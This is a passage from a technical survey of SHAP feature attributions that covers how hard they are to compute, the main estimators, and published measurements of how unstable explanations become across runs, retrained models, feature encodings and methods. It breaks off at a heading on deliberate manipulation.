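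SHAP values are easy to compute for linear models, decision trees and sums of trees, because their average predictions are. They are #P-hard to compute for logistic regression and for neural networks with sigmoid activations. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logic puzzle, which most computer scientists believe no fast method can do.

SHAP values are surprisingly hard to compute for logistic regression, one of the simplest models in use. The model takes a weighted sum of its features, as a linear model does, and then converts this sum (the log-odds) into a probability. The conversion causes the difficulty, so the formula for linear models still applies when explaining the log-odds instead of the probability.

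*On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2021) extends the easy cases to a large family of logical circuits that includes yes/no decision trees. It also shows that SHAP values are hard to compute for simple lists of alternative conditions, such as "reject if income is low and debt is high, or if there was a recent default".

| Model | Value function | Exact computation |
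|---|---|---|
| Linear model, decision tree, sum of trees | Independent features | Fast |
| Deterministic and decomposable circuit | Independent features | Fast |
| Logistic regression (as a probability), sigmoid network | Independent features | #P-hard |
| List of alternative conditions | Independent features | #P-hard |
| Model that returns one feature | Conditional, naive Bayes data | NP-hard |
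| Model that returns one feature | Conditional, matching rows in a data set | #P-hard |

Conditional SHAP values can be hard to compute even for a model that returns one of its features unchanged. One example is naive Bayes data, where every other feature depends only on the returned one. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that deciding whether a conditional SHAP value exceeds a given number is then NP-hard, and most computer scientists believe that NP-hard problems have no fast method. Marginal SHAP values for the same model are trivial to compute, because the returned feature gets its value minus its average and the rest get zero.

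*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) proves that marginal and baseline SHAP are also intractable for a range of neural networks and for tree ensemble classifiers. The fast computation for sums of trees does not apply to these classifiers, because they turn the trees' outputs into a class, so the final output is no longer a sum.

Even approximating SHAP values can be hard. Under widely held assumptions, Arenas and colleagues prove that, for lists of alternative conditions, no efficient method can guarantee an answer within a chosen percentage of the true SHAP value or always determine which of two features has the higher value. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, give a simple reason why percentage guarantees fail. Suppose every coalition is worth zero, except possibly one. If there is no exception,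 all the attributions are zero. If there is one, some features have attributions slightly above or below zero. A method with a percentage guarantee would have to tell these cases apart, which can mean checking every coalition.

These are worst-case results, so a particular model may still be easy to explain. But they mean that general-purpose software cannot guarantee a correct ranking in a reasonable amount of time.

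### Sampling orders

Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, sort 24 algorithms by how they remove features and how they keep the calculation feasible. The simplest general method is permutation sampling, which goes back to the definition of the Shapley value:

1. Draw a random order of the features and a random background row.
2. Starting from the background row, switch the features to the explained input's values one at a time, in that order.
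3. Credit each feature with the change in output when it switches.
4. Repeat with new orders and rows, and average each feature's credits.

Each pass takes n + 1 model outputs and produces a contribution for every feature. In the sickness example, where a healthy person is the baseline, fever contributes 5 in one order and −3 in the other, so its SHAP value is the average, 1. An estimate from 100 random orders is typically off by about 0.4. Reducing that error to 0.04 takes 10,000 orders, because the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of orders.

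### Kernel SHAP

Kernel SHAP gets more out of each model output by using it to estimate all the attributions at once. It treats the additive explanation as a regression line and fits it to the worth of different coalitions. Lundberg and Lee prove that the fit gives exactly the Shapley values if it includes every coalition and minimizes

Σ π(S) × [v(S) − φ₀ − Σ φᵢ]²

where the inner sum covers the features in S. The weight, or kernel, is

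π(S) = (n − 1) / [C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|)]

and C(n, |S|) is the number of coalitions with |S| features. With four features, a coalition of one has a weight of 3/(4 × 1 × 3) = 1/4, a coalition of two has 3/(6 × 2 × 2) = 1/8, and a coalition of three has 1/4 again. The empty and full coalitions have infinite weight. In practice, this means that the software fixes φ₀ at the base value and requires the attributions to add up to the difference between the prediction and the base value.

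In the sickness score, fever alone and cough alone are each worth 5 and have equal weight, and the two attributions must add up to 2. The closest fit is 1 each, which is the Shapley value. This fit to the model is very poor, since it puts fever alone at 1 instead of 5, but the theorem does not require a good fit.

With more features, Kernel SHAP fits the regression to a sample of coalitions, drawn with probabilities proportional to their weights. Lundberg and Lee compared it with the older sampling method on two decision trees, one using all 10 of its features and the other using 3 of 100. They ran each method 200 times at each sample size, and Kernel SHAP needed fewer model outputs to reach similar accuracy. They fitted the regression with a debiased lasso, which favours zero coefficients and so suits a tree with 97 unused features.

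Most of the error is random scatter. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020), by Ian Covert and Su-In Lee, tested the method on a single prediction of income from census data and found almost no bias, meaning the average over many runs was close to correct. A provably unbiased alternative did worse because its results varied more. Pairing each sampled coalition with its complement, which contains all the other features, helped a lot.

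### A better way to choose coalitions

The kernel weights set how much each coalition counts in the regression, but they are not the best probabilities for sampling coalitions. With 100 features, Kernel SHAP draws coalitions of one feature about 25 times as often as coalitions of 50. Musco and Witter instead sample by leverage scores, a standard measure of how hard it would be to replace one data point in a regression with the others. They prove that a coalition S has leverage score 1/C(n, |S|), so their method picks a size from 1 to n − 1 with equal probability, then picks a coalition of that size at random.

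They call the method Leverage SHAP. It needs a number of coalitions roughly proportional to n log n, plus a term that grows with the accuracy required. With high probability, the fit's squared error is then at most 1 + ε times the smallest possible, where ε is the tolerance the user picks. For the attributions themselves, the guarantee is

squared error ≤ ε × γ × (sum of the squared SHAP values)

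where γ compares the part of the coalitions' worth that an additive explanation misses with the part it captures. A purely additive model has γ = 0, so the estimate is exact. Strong interactions raise γ and weaken the guarantee. On four small data sets γ was usually below 1, but computing it requires evaluating every coalition, so users with many features can't check their own.

Musco and Witter tested the method on eight data sets, using tree models so that they could compute the exact answers. Its error was on average 50% lower than that of the SHAP library's Kernel SHAP. That average overstates the method's advantage, because it includes data sets with 8 to 12 features, where it is feasible to evaluate all 256 to 4,096 coalitions. On the four data sets with many features, the average reduction was about 35%.

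Pairing made a bigger difference than the new probabilities. Musco and Witter tested the methods on Communities, a data set where all of them did relatively badly, with ten coalitions per feature. Plain Kernel SHAP's typical error was about 34% of the overall size of the attributions, compared with 15% for the library's version, which uses pairing, and 12% for Leverage SHAP. Musco and Witter note that later research has also proved guarantees for Kernel SHAP.

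### TreeSHAP and its two value functions

SHAP values for trees can be computed without sampling coalitions. TreeSHAP, which Lundberg and colleagues introduced in their work on consistency, originally handled absent features using training-row counts stored in the tree. When a node splits on a present feature, this version follows the branch that the explained input takes. When the feature is absent, it follows both branches and weights each by its share of the training rows that reached the node.

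Doing this separately for every coalition would take time proportional to T × L × 2ⁿ for T trees with up to L leaves each. TreeSHAP handles all the coalitions in one pass by recording what share of the coalitions of each size reaches each leaf. It tracks each size separately because the Shapley weights depend on coalition size. This takes time proportional to T × L × D², where D is the depth of the deepest tree. Explaining one prediction of a model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features took 0.08 seconds.

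Lundberg and colleagues described the result as exact conditional SHAP. Van den Broeck and colleagues show that it can't be, because computing exact conditional SHAP values for trees is #P-hard. Model A, the earlier tree that splits on fever first and outputs 80 for patients with both symptoms and 0 for the rest, illustrates the error. Suppose 40% of patients have both symptoms, 40% have neither, and 10% have each symptom alone. The average score is then 32. The patient whose score is being explained has both symptoms.

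| Value function | Worth of fever alone | Worth of cough alone | Fever's attribution | Cough's attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 64 | 64 | 24 | 24 |
| Marginal | 40 | 40 | 24 | 24 |
| Tree counts | 64 | 40 | 36 | 12 |

The counts at the cough question cover only patients with fever, so they reflect the correlation between the symptoms. The counts at the fever question cover everyone, so they stay the same when the cough is known. Fever therefore gets three times as much credit as cough, although the two symptoms have identical roles in the model and the data. A tree that gave the same scores but had the cough question first would reverse the attributions. This error does not vary between runs, and more computing time does not reduce it.

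The SHAP library also has a version of TreeSHAP that computes marginal SHAP values from background rows. For each background row and each leaf, it finds which features must be present to reach the leaf and which must be absent. If a leaf with value u needs a features present and b absent, each feature that must be present gets u × (a − 1)! × b!/(a + b)!, and each that must be absent gets −u × a! × (b − 1)!/(a + b)!. The factorial fractions are the shares of orders in which adding the feature opens or closes the path to the leaf. Summing over leaves and averaging over rows gives exact marginal SHAP values for those background rows. The running time grows with the number of rows.

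### Deep SHAP

Deep SHAP is a fast approximation for neural networks. It breaks a network into simple parts whose SHAP values have a formula, such as a weighted sum or an activation function with one input. For each part, it computes a multiplier by dividing the SHAP value by the difference between the input and its reference value. It then multiplies these multipliers together from the output back to the features, much as the chain rule combines slopes.

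Deep SHAP's shortcut treats each part of the network as a straight line between its reference value and its actual value. For example, a network might output x₁ + x₂ − 1 when this is positive and 0 otherwise, with the input (2, 1) and the reference (0, 0). The weighted sum rises by 3, from −1 to 2, while the output rises by 2, so the multiplier is 2/3. Deep SHAP therefore gives 1.33 to x₁ and 0.67 to x₂. The exact Shapley values are 1.5 and 0.5, because changing x₂ from its reference value to its actual value adds 0 to the output if done before changing x₁ and 1 if done after. Both pairs add up to 2, the total rise in the output.

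### Too few coalitions or too few rows

When marginal SHAP averages over a population, an estimate can be wrong because it used too few coalitions or too few background rows. Using more coalitions does not fix the error from having too few rows. The earlier linear credit model, for example, adds 2 points per $1,000 of income. If incomes have a standard deviation of $30,000, the average of 100 random rows is typically off by $3,000, so income's attribution is off by 6 points. All of this error comes from the rows, because the formula for linear models does not sample coalitions.

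This is an estimation error only if the rows stand in for a larger population. If a lender deliberately compares an applicant with 100 particular customers, the attribution relative to those customers is exact.

Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression*, reduce this error with a method they call "compress then explain". They use kernel thinning to select a small set of rows whose averages, for a wide class of smooth functions, are as close as possible to those of the full data. The largest remaining gap between the two averages, over all functions in the class, is the maximum mean discrepancy. They prove that the error in any coalition's worth is at most this discrepancy times a bound on the model's output.

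They tested the method on neural networks for five data sets, repeating each sampling 33 times and treating the explanation based on the full validation data as correct. For Kernel SHAP, the error was 38–40% lower than with random rows on the four data sets with reported results. For permutation sampling, it was 21–45% lower across all five. The results also varied about half as much on average. In wider tests of several explanation methods, random sampling often needed two to three times as many rows to be as accurate.

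Choosing 128 rows out of 20,000 took less than a second. Running Kernel SHAP with 128 rows for about 9,000 people took half an hour, roughly a sixtieth of the time needed with the full data. Leverage SHAP and this method address different errors, and a user can combine them.

### Which properties survive

Of the three properties in the uniqueness theorem, missingness is easy to preserve in an estimate because software can assign zero to any feature the input lacks. Most estimators also preserve local accuracy when they compute the base value from the same rows as the attributions.

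| Method | What remains approximate | Do the attributions add up? |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling separately for each feature | Coalitions and rows | Only roughly |
| Sampling whole orders | Coalitions and rows | Yes |
| Kernel SHAP and Leverage SHAP | Coalitions and rows | Yes |
| TreeSHAP with tree counts | How absent features vary | Yes |
| TreeSHAP with background rows | Rows | Yes |
| Deep SHAP | Interactions and reference values | Yes |

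Kernel SHAP fixes the sum of the SHAP values before it estimates anything else, so a correct sum is no evidence that the individual values are correct. Any credit it wrongly gives to one feature must come from the others.

Kernel SHAP's estimates can be badly wrong. Suppose a model multiplies three features and ignores a fourth, and all four are 1 in the input and 0 in the baseline. The prediction is 1, and the exact attributions are 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 0. Suppose Kernel SHAP samples only six coalitions: each of the first three features alone, and the complement of each. The model outputs 0 for all six, and each has weight 1/4 in the regression. Because the attributions must sum to 1, a used feature's attribution would have to be 0 to fit its own coalition and 1 to fit the complement, so the regression gives it 1/2. The three used features then total 3/2, so the unused feature gets −1/2.

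Consistency fails in the same example. Suppose the model instead outputs 2 when all four features are 1, and its other outputs stay the same. The fourth feature now affects the output, and its exact attribution rises from 0 to 1/4. But with the same six coalitions, Kernel SHAP's estimate falls from −1/2 to −1.

Permutation sampling avoids both problems if it uses the same orders and rows for the two models. Switching an unused feature never changes the output, so the feature gets exactly zero in every pass. The estimate is also consistent, like any other weighted average over orders. However, a small sample of orders can violate symmetry, because one of two interchangeable features may come first more often than the other.

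### Pixels with no connection to the network

Kar, Lorini and Masquelier (2026), in *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models*, tested whether the SHAP library assigns credit to inputs that cannot affect a model. They trained spiking networks to recognize handwritten digits in 784-pixel images. Each neuron in a spiking network either fires or stays silent at each time step. The connection weights could take only two or three values, including zero, and a pixel whose weights are all zero cannot affect the output.

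They marked a pixel as relevant if its SHAP value was above a threshold δ or below −δ, then counted the marked pixels that had only zero-weight connections.

| Samples | Computation time (seconds) | Marked pixels with zero-weight connections |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.7 | 57.45% |
| 100,000 | 38.3 | 46.34% |
| 1,000,000 | 173.6 | 36.95% |

Their headline figure of 47% is the average of these three rows, so it doesn't describe any particular setting. Adding a row for ten million samples would probably have lowered it.

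Kar and colleagues blame SHAP's treatment of the network as a black box, but that can't be the whole explanation, because exact marginal SHAP also treats the network as a black box and assigns zero to every unconnected pixel. The value function could be responsible if they used conditional SHAP, because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated and, as *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) notes, correlation can give unused features nonzero values. But the library's general-purpose estimators compute marginal SHAP, and Kar and colleagues do not state which estimator they used.

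Sampling error fits the results better than a problem with the value function, which would remain at any number of samples. The share of unconnected pixels fell by about ten percentage points with each tenfold increase in samples. But three data points are too few to tell whether the share would eventually reach zero, and ten thousand samples is only about 13 per pixel, if each sample is one coalition.

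The threshold δ matters as much as the sampling. If δ is smaller than the typical estimation error, the test will mark unconnected pixels because of noise alone. Kar and colleagues kept δ fixed but don't report its value or what share of all 784 pixels had no connections. If that share was about half, picking pixels at random would have produced a figure close to 47%.

Some of the networks also convert each image into spikes at random. If the SHAP calculation repeated that step, the output could change by chance when an unconnected pixel was switched, and the pixel would get credit for the change.

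The most likely explanation is therefore estimation error combined with a low threshold. Permutation sampling would be a good check because, with the spikes held fixed, it gives every unconnected pixel exactly zero, however few orders it uses. Any nonzero values would then be evidence of a different cause.

Kar and colleagues' own method searches for a minimal sufficient set of pixels, and they prove that such a set never includes an unconnected pixel. For the networks whose weights can take only two values, the faster version of the search took 3 to 8 minutes on average and returned sets of about 100 to 200 pixels. SHAP users can get some protection against unconnected pixels by repeating the estimate and ignoring any attribution that is small compared with its variation between runs.

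## Measurements of stability across runs, models and data encodings

Several teams have measured how much SHAP estimates vary on real data when the calculation is repeated. They have also measured the effects of retraining the model, re-encoding a feature or switching to another explanation method. Attributions may change because of estimation error, because two models use the features differently, or because the second calculation measures something different, such as how an applicant compares with a different set of customers.

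None of these changes contradicts the uniqueness theorem's consistency property, which lets attributions differ whenever the features' marginal contributions do.

### Five runs for each person

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, explained the same predictions five times each and compared the results. Their term "explanation multiplicity" means that one procedure gives several different explanations of a single decision, with no sign that any of them is faulty. They used four data sets:

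| Data set | What the model predicts | Rows | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | Bad credit risk | 988 | 16 |
| Diabetes | Onset of diabetes | 392 | 8 |
| ACS Income | Income above $50,000 | 45,960 | 8 |
| Give Me Some Credit | Serious delinquency within two years | 45,000 | 10 |

The team trained five models on each dataset: a decision tree, a random forest, a boosted-tree model (XGBoost), a simple neural network and FT-Transformer, a neural network designed for tables. Each explanation used 100 background rows. Separate random seeds controlled the training and the choice of background rows, so the team could rerun SHAP on a fixed model or retrain the model while keeping the explainer's seed fixed. Five runs give ten pairs of explanations to compare for each person.

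The usual way to compare two explanations is the straight-line distance between them, the square root of the summed squared differences in attributions. Hwang and colleagues added two measures that rank features by the absolute size of their attributions, because people mostly read explanations as lists of top features.

Top-3 overlap is the number of features in both top threes divided by the number in either. If one run lists income, debt and age, and another lists income, debt and savings, the overlap is 2/4, or 0.5. Rank-biased overlap scores agreement at each depth (the top feature, the top two, and so on), like the measure that Marques-Silva and colleagues used for nuSHAP, but it covers the full rankings. With ten features, each depth counts nine-tenths as much as the one before, compared with half in the nuSHAP measure.

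To provide a reference point for the raw scores, the team also calculated how much two artificial explanations would disagree. For rankings, they made two slightly shuffled copies of one feature order. Each pair of features that a copy put in the wrong order multiplied that copy's probability by q, which they set to 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5. For distances, they twice divided a total attribution of 0.4 among the features at random, with most of it going to the top third on average. The threshold in each case is the lowest typical disagreement across the settings they tried. They present these thresholds as reference points, not as statistical tests.

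### How often the top feature changes

Results were least stable for FT-Transformer on Give Me Some Credit. The top feature differed in 42.9% of pairs of runs with random background rows, and in 32.0% with rows chosen by "compress then explain", the method that Baniecki and colleagues designed to make a small sample resemble the full data. For comparison, about half of all pairs would disagree if every person's two largest attributions were exactly tied.

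| Data set (FT-Transformer) | People explained | Pairs that disagree, random rows | Pairs that disagree, compressed rows | People whose top feature ever changed, random / compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 198 | 4.4% | 4.9% | 8.1% / 10.1% |
| Diabetes | 79 | 5.9% | 7.3% | 11.4% / 15.2% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 9,000 | 42.9% | 32.0% | 67.7% / 62.0% |

On the two small data sets, the top feature was fairly stable and the better sampler did not help. The set of top three features was less stable everywhere. With random rows, this set changed in 24% to 30% of pairs on the other three data sets and in 49% on Give Me Some Credit, again for FT-Transformer.

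Sampling of coalitions cannot explain the result for Give Me Some Credit, because the software evaluated all 1,024 coalitions of the ten features. Each run's attributions were therefore exact for its own 100 rows, and the variation between runs is estimation error only if those rows are used to represent all of a lender's customers.

Hwang and colleagues compared conditional with marginal SHAP for the two neural networks on Diabetes. Conditional SHAP reduced disagreement about the top feature but did not eliminate it. The top feature differed in 5.2% and 5.8% of pairs under conditional SHAP, against 7.1% and 9.0% under marginal SHAP. The conditional calculation also varies from run to run because it has to sample likely values for the absent features.

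All of these figures come from five runs and one train-test split of each data set. They show that the top feature can be unstable, but not how often this happens with SHAP in general, since the rate differed almost tenfold between two credit data sets.

### Near-ties and lenient thresholds

The distance measure counted a pair as wrong if its distance was above a threshold. With 100 background rows, the share of such pairs rounded to 0% for every data set and model.

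Near-ties can produce this combination. If two features get attributions of 0.020 and 0.018 in one run, and 0.018 and 0.020 in the next, the distance between the explanations is about 0.003, but the top feature has changed. Hwang and colleagues found that several of the most changeable features had small average attributions, which fits this account. They did not measure the gaps between neighbouring features for individual people, so near-ties are a likely but undemonstrated cause.

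The thresholds also exaggerate the contrast. The distance threshold assumes a total attribution of 0.4 on every data set, which gives a threshold of about 0.125 for ten features. On Give Me Some Credit, explanations based on 100 random rows were on average only 0.006 to 0.010 away from those based on all the training rows, so the distances could have been ten times larger without crossing the threshold. The top-3 threshold is stricter, because replacing one feature is enough to cross it. The top-feature figures deserve more weight because they do not depend on any threshold.

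SHAP does not seem unusually prone to near-ties between features. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) measures a method's stability by how clearly its attributions separate the features. SHAP's rankings were more separable than those of the other methods compared, for models including decision trees.

How much a near-tie matters depends on whether the reader sees the values. Someone who sees 0.020 and 0.018 can tell that the two features are about equally important. A rejected applicant who receives only a list of the main reasons can't tell this, and might spend a year working on whichever reason happened to come first.

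### Confident predictions

Hwang and colleagues compared the stability of explanations for confident predictions, with probabilities of at most 0.1 or at least 0.9, and borderline ones, with probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6. Explanations were generally less stable for borderline predictions, but on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the feature rankings for confident predictions were sometimes less stable. A lender who checked only borderline decisions by hand could therefore miss some unstable explanations.

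They suggest that small attributions are the reason, which is plausible because only 6.7% of people in that data set defaulted. A predicted risk of 2% is confident but also close to the average, so the attributions of the ten features add up to a difference of less than five percentage points, and small errors can change their ranking. The ranking should be more stable for a confident prediction far from the average, because the total difference is larger. The study did not test whether the low default rate was the cause.

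Near-ties are not the whole story, however. The paper's opening example is an applicant in German Credit whom FT-Transformer rated a bad risk with a probability of 0.94. Here is how some of the applicant's features fared in five runs:

| Feature | Range of attributions | Range of ranks | Runs in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1 to 4 | 3 |
| Checking account | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1 to 5 | 3 |
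| Credit amount | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1 to 6 | 3 |
| Credit history | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3 to 11 | 3 |
| Duration of the loan | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2 to 5 | 2 |
| Existing credits | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2 to 11 | 1 |

The attribution for existing credits was 0.004 in at least one run and 0.084 in another, which made it one of the least important features in one case and one of the most important in the other. This is a large error in the attribution itself. Some of it may come from sampling, because the software used only 1,024 of the 65,536 possible coalitions of 16 features, and the team could not fully control the randomness in how they were sampled.

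The applicant is also far from typical. None of this applicant's features ranked in the top three in four or more of the five runs, whereas the median applicant in German Credit had three that did.

### Clustering the background data

A common way to get steadier results is to replace the background data with the centres of clusters found by k-means. In these experiments, this made the explanations much more repeatable but moved them away from those computed with the full training data.

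The most reliable comparison is for the decision tree on Give Me Some Credit. Its top three features differed from the full-data top three in 6% of cases when the background was 100 random rows, 16% when it was compressed rows, and 89% when it was 100 cluster centres. The neural networks showed a similar pattern, but their figures are less reliable. Some of their sampled and full-data explanations added up to different predictions, by as much as 0.216 for FT-Transformer, so something besides the background had also changed.

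Clustering has this effect because a model's output at the centre of a cluster can differ from its average output for the customers in that cluster. Suppose a model outputs 1 for anyone who uses more than 90% of their credit limit and 0 for everyone else. In a cluster of 100 customers, 90 use 20% of their limit and ten use 95%, so the model's average output is 0.1. The centre of the cluster is at 27.5%, where the output is 0, so the comparison no longer reflects the outputs for the ten heavy borrowers. Every run leaves out much the same people because it forms much the same clusters.

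An explanation computed from cluster centres can be exact for those centres, but it compares a person with a set of averages that may not resemble any customer, instead of with the full data. Someone who uses it as a substitute for an explanation based on the full data gets an error that repeated runs will not reveal.

### Using more background rows

The SHAP library's documentation suggests that 100 random rows are enough for the background dataset. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, using records of 44,918 intensive-care admissions. They trained a neural network to predict which patients would die in hospital, then explained its predictions for 13,476 admissions with the library's version of Deep SHAP. For each background size from 100 to 1,000 rows, they drew 100 different samples.

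Increasing the number of rows from 100 to 1,000 reduced the variance of every feature's SHAP values, by a factor of 5 for heart rate and 23 for sodium. This roughly matches the factor of about 10 expected from sampling theory. The model and the patients stayed the same, so the variance is estimation error.

They ranked features for the whole model by adding up each feature's absolute SHAP values over all the admissions. They then split each ranking into quarters and compared the quarters using two measures: the overlap in membership, and a score from machine translation that counts how many pairs of neighbouring features appear in the same order in both rankings. The second measure is much stricter, since swapping the last two features in "a, b, c" breaks both pairs.

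| Background rows | Average overlap in membership | Average score for exact order |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.868 | 0.432 |
| 500 | 0.904 | 0.557 |
| 1,000 | 0.924 | 0.644 |

Even 100 rows were enough to show roughly which features mattered most to the model, but 1,000 did not settle their exact order. Yuan and colleagues also report that the top and bottom quarters of the ranking were more stable than the middle ones, and conclude that SHAP ranks moderately important features less reliably. Part of that pattern is built into the measure, because a feature can leave a middle quarter by rising or falling but can leave the top or bottom quarter in only one direction. The study also covers just one network and one data set.

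Hwang and colleagues extended the range to 1,600 rows. For FT-Transformer on Give Me Some Credit, the share of pairs with different top three features fell from 49% to 19%. On Diabetes, using all 313 training rows eliminated disagreement because the software evaluated every coalition instead of a sample. On German Credit, the top three still changed in about 9% to 13% of pairs for the neural networks when all 790 training rows were used. This remaining variation came from sampling coalitions, so more rows could not reduce it.

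That second source of error is much worse in tables with many features. The team also explained predictions of heart-rhythm disorders from 278 features, using 1,024 coalitions, or fewer than four per feature. They set the software to give nonzero attributions to only ten features. The top feature differed in 34% to 38% of pairs of runs on the same patient, and the two sets of ten overlapped by only about a third. Anyone who uses SHAP on a table this wide should test whether there are enough rows and coalitions before reading the ranking.

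### Retrained models

Retraining a model with a new random seed can change its explanations even if its accuracy stays the same. In the comparison by Hwang and colleagues, which used two small data sets (German Credit and Diabetes) and two large ones, retraining generally changed explanations more than rerunning SHAP did on the small data sets, but rerunning SHAP had the bigger effect on the large ones. A plausible reason is that more models can fit the data equally well when there are only a few hundred training rows.

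*EvoXplain* (Bensmail, 2025) proposes a diagnostic that checks whether accurate models from repeated training runs reach their predictions in different ways. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds that different types of model can make the same predictions but have different feature attributions.

Two models can make the same decision and still have considerably different explanations, because their predicted probabilities can differ. For example, both can reject an applicant while one gives a default probability of 0.55 and the other 0.95.

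Such differences exist between the models themselves, so a better estimator would only show them more clearly. A researcher looking for the causes of a disease should therefore train several models and report only the features that matter in most of them.

### Age in bins and race in groups

Analysts often group ages into bins or merge small categories before training a model. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, measured how such choices affect SHAP explanations. They used XGBoost to predict whether 46,144 people in 2018 census survey records from Virginia earned more than $50,000.

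In one set of experiments, the model was retrained on each new encoding. The importance of age rose with the number of bins. For people whose top feature had been age, binning often pushed it down by three to five places, and in some cases age moved by as many as 20. The data have only eight features, so age can move 20 places only because the ranking counts each category of a feature, such as each type of job, as a separate entry. Many of these entries probably have tiny attributions, so a small change in age's attribution can move it past a lot of them.

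They did the same for race, replacing the original categories with a single group and "everyone else". The average attribution of race fell for every choice of group. This again reflects true differences between the models, because a model that receives only "White" or "not White" cannot use that feature to treat Black and Asian applicants differently, although it may still do so through other features.

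They also changed the encoding without retraining. For one person, they sorted ages into 12 bins of equal width and replaced each age with the median of its bin. The size of age's attribution fell from 0.99 to 0.37, and age dropped from first place to fifth. The model still predicted a low income.

What happens in this second case was unclear until Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, worked it out. Kernel SHAP builds its test rows by combining some of the person's values with some from a background row. Rounding the ages after combining the rows gives the same result as rounding them beforehand. Explaining a fixed model through binned ages is therefore exactly the same as explaining the original model for a person with a rounded age, compared with background people who also have rounded ages. With a function q that rounds age, a model f, a person x and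 background data B:

SHAP of f(q(·)) at x, against B = SHAP of f at q(x), against q(B)

The explanation thus changes because binning changes the input being explained. With three equal bins in Patel's data, for example, everyone under about 41 is assigned an age of 29.2, so a 40-year-old gets an explanation that is correct for someone almost 11 years younger.

Patel also measured the size of the effect for 120 people, using a random forest trained on an older set of census records. The table compares the median change in age's attribution with the change from rerunning Kernel SHAP, which was 0.00036. Attributions are in units of probability, so 0.0215 is about two percentage points.

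| Bins for age | Median change in attribution | Multiple of the rerun change | People with a large change but the same predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of equal width | 0.0215 | 59 | 94% |
| 5 of equal width | 0.0033 | 9 | 73% |
| 10 of equal width | 0.0012 | 3 | 52% |
| 3 of equal size | 0.0062 | 17 | 90% |
| 5 of equal size | 0.0036 | 10 | 85% |
| 10 of equal size | 0.0009 | 2 | 45% |

A change counts as "large" here if it exceeds 95% of the changes between reruns. This threshold is low because the reruns appear to have varied only the coalitions and kept the same 40 background rows. Drawing new background rows for each rerun would have raised the threshold and lowered every multiple in the table.

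The median rank correlation between Patel's original and binned explanations was at least 0.979, where 1 means identical rankings, and the typical person's top three features stayed the same. This is compatible with the 2025 results from Hwang and colleagues, which emphasized the most extreme cases, while Patel reports medians. Patel also treated each categorical feature as a single entry, so features could move among only 12 positions in the ranking. Coarse binning can therefore badly distort a feature's attribution for some people while making little difference to most people's lists of top features.

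### A slightly different person

Käsbohrer, Mair and Jiang (2026), in *Assessing Explanation Fragility of SHAP using Counterfactuals*, designed a test of whether almost identical applicants receive almost identical explanations. They use a program called DiCE to generate realistic variations of a person that would receive a different decision. They pool the variations from several random seeds, remove duplicates and keep those closest to the person. Then they measure how much each feature's attribution differs between the person and these variations.

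They applied the test to four data sets commonly used in fairness research, with logistic regression, a neural network and several kinds of decision tree. They used the same background data for all explanations of a model, which removes one source of noise. They report that small, realistic changes can shift attributions a lot. They also compare stability between groups of people, since explanations might be less dependable for one group than for another.

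A large shift in this test may be correct, because the explanations are for different inputs. The neighbours get a different decision, so the model's output differs, and local accuracy requires the attributions to differ too.

The team explained the log-odds of the logistic regression, so the formula for linear models applies. If income has a weight of 0.1 per $1,000 and a neighbour earns $5,000 more, the marginal SHAP value of income rises by exactly 0.5, and no other attribution changes unless its own feature does. In a decision tree, the same $5,000 might cross a threshold and send the neighbour down another branch, which changes the prediction and possibly many attributions. The jump in SHAP values would then be correct, because the model treats the two people very differently.

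### Disagreement with other methods

Data scientists often run several explanation methods on one prediction and get conflicting answers. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 had run into this. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another. Nearly all said the numbers from different methods were not comparable, so they looked at whether the methods agreed on the top features, their order and their signs.

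The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets: two tables, a collection of news articles and a collection of images. The methods were Kernel SHAP, LIME and four that use a neural network's gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each feature changes. One of the tables described criminal defendants using seven features. For a neural network trained on that table, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for at least some defendants.

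Sampling error is unlikely to be the main cause, because the team ran the sampling methods until the results settled or used far more samples than usual. Most of the disagreement is better explained by the methods measuring different things. In the linear credit model that adds 2 points per $1,000 of income, SHAP gives income an attribution of zero for an applicant with exactly average income, because that income doesn't move the score away from the average. The plain gradient for income is 2, because an extra $1,000 would still raise the score by 2 points, and both numbers are correct. Sarpong and Commey argue more generally that asking which of two conflicting methods is right usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers.

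The image results support this reading. Kernel SHAP and LIME had a rank correlation of 0.90 on images, far higher than on the other data. Both methods explain an image by hiding regions of it and fitting a linear regression to the model's outputs, so they measure nearly the same thing. On the news articles, where each word is a feature, Kernel SHAP's average rank correlation with the other methods was only 0.11, compared with 0.27 for LIME.

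In an online study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people, 12 of whom had also taken part in the interviews, pairs of explanations chosen because they conflicted. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose Kernel SHAP 66.7% of the time and the least popular method, which multiplies the gradient by the input, 7.0% of the time. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or how recently it was published, and another third concerned which explanation matched their intuition. Just under a quarter were that SHAP and LIME are better suited to tabular data.

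Choosing the explanation that matches one's intuition is the worst of these habits, because it discards the results that could reveal a fault in the model. It is sounder to choose the method before seeing any results, based on whether the question is how a small change in the input would affect the prediction or why the prediction differs from the average.

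## Deliberate manipulation: what tests found and how well defences work

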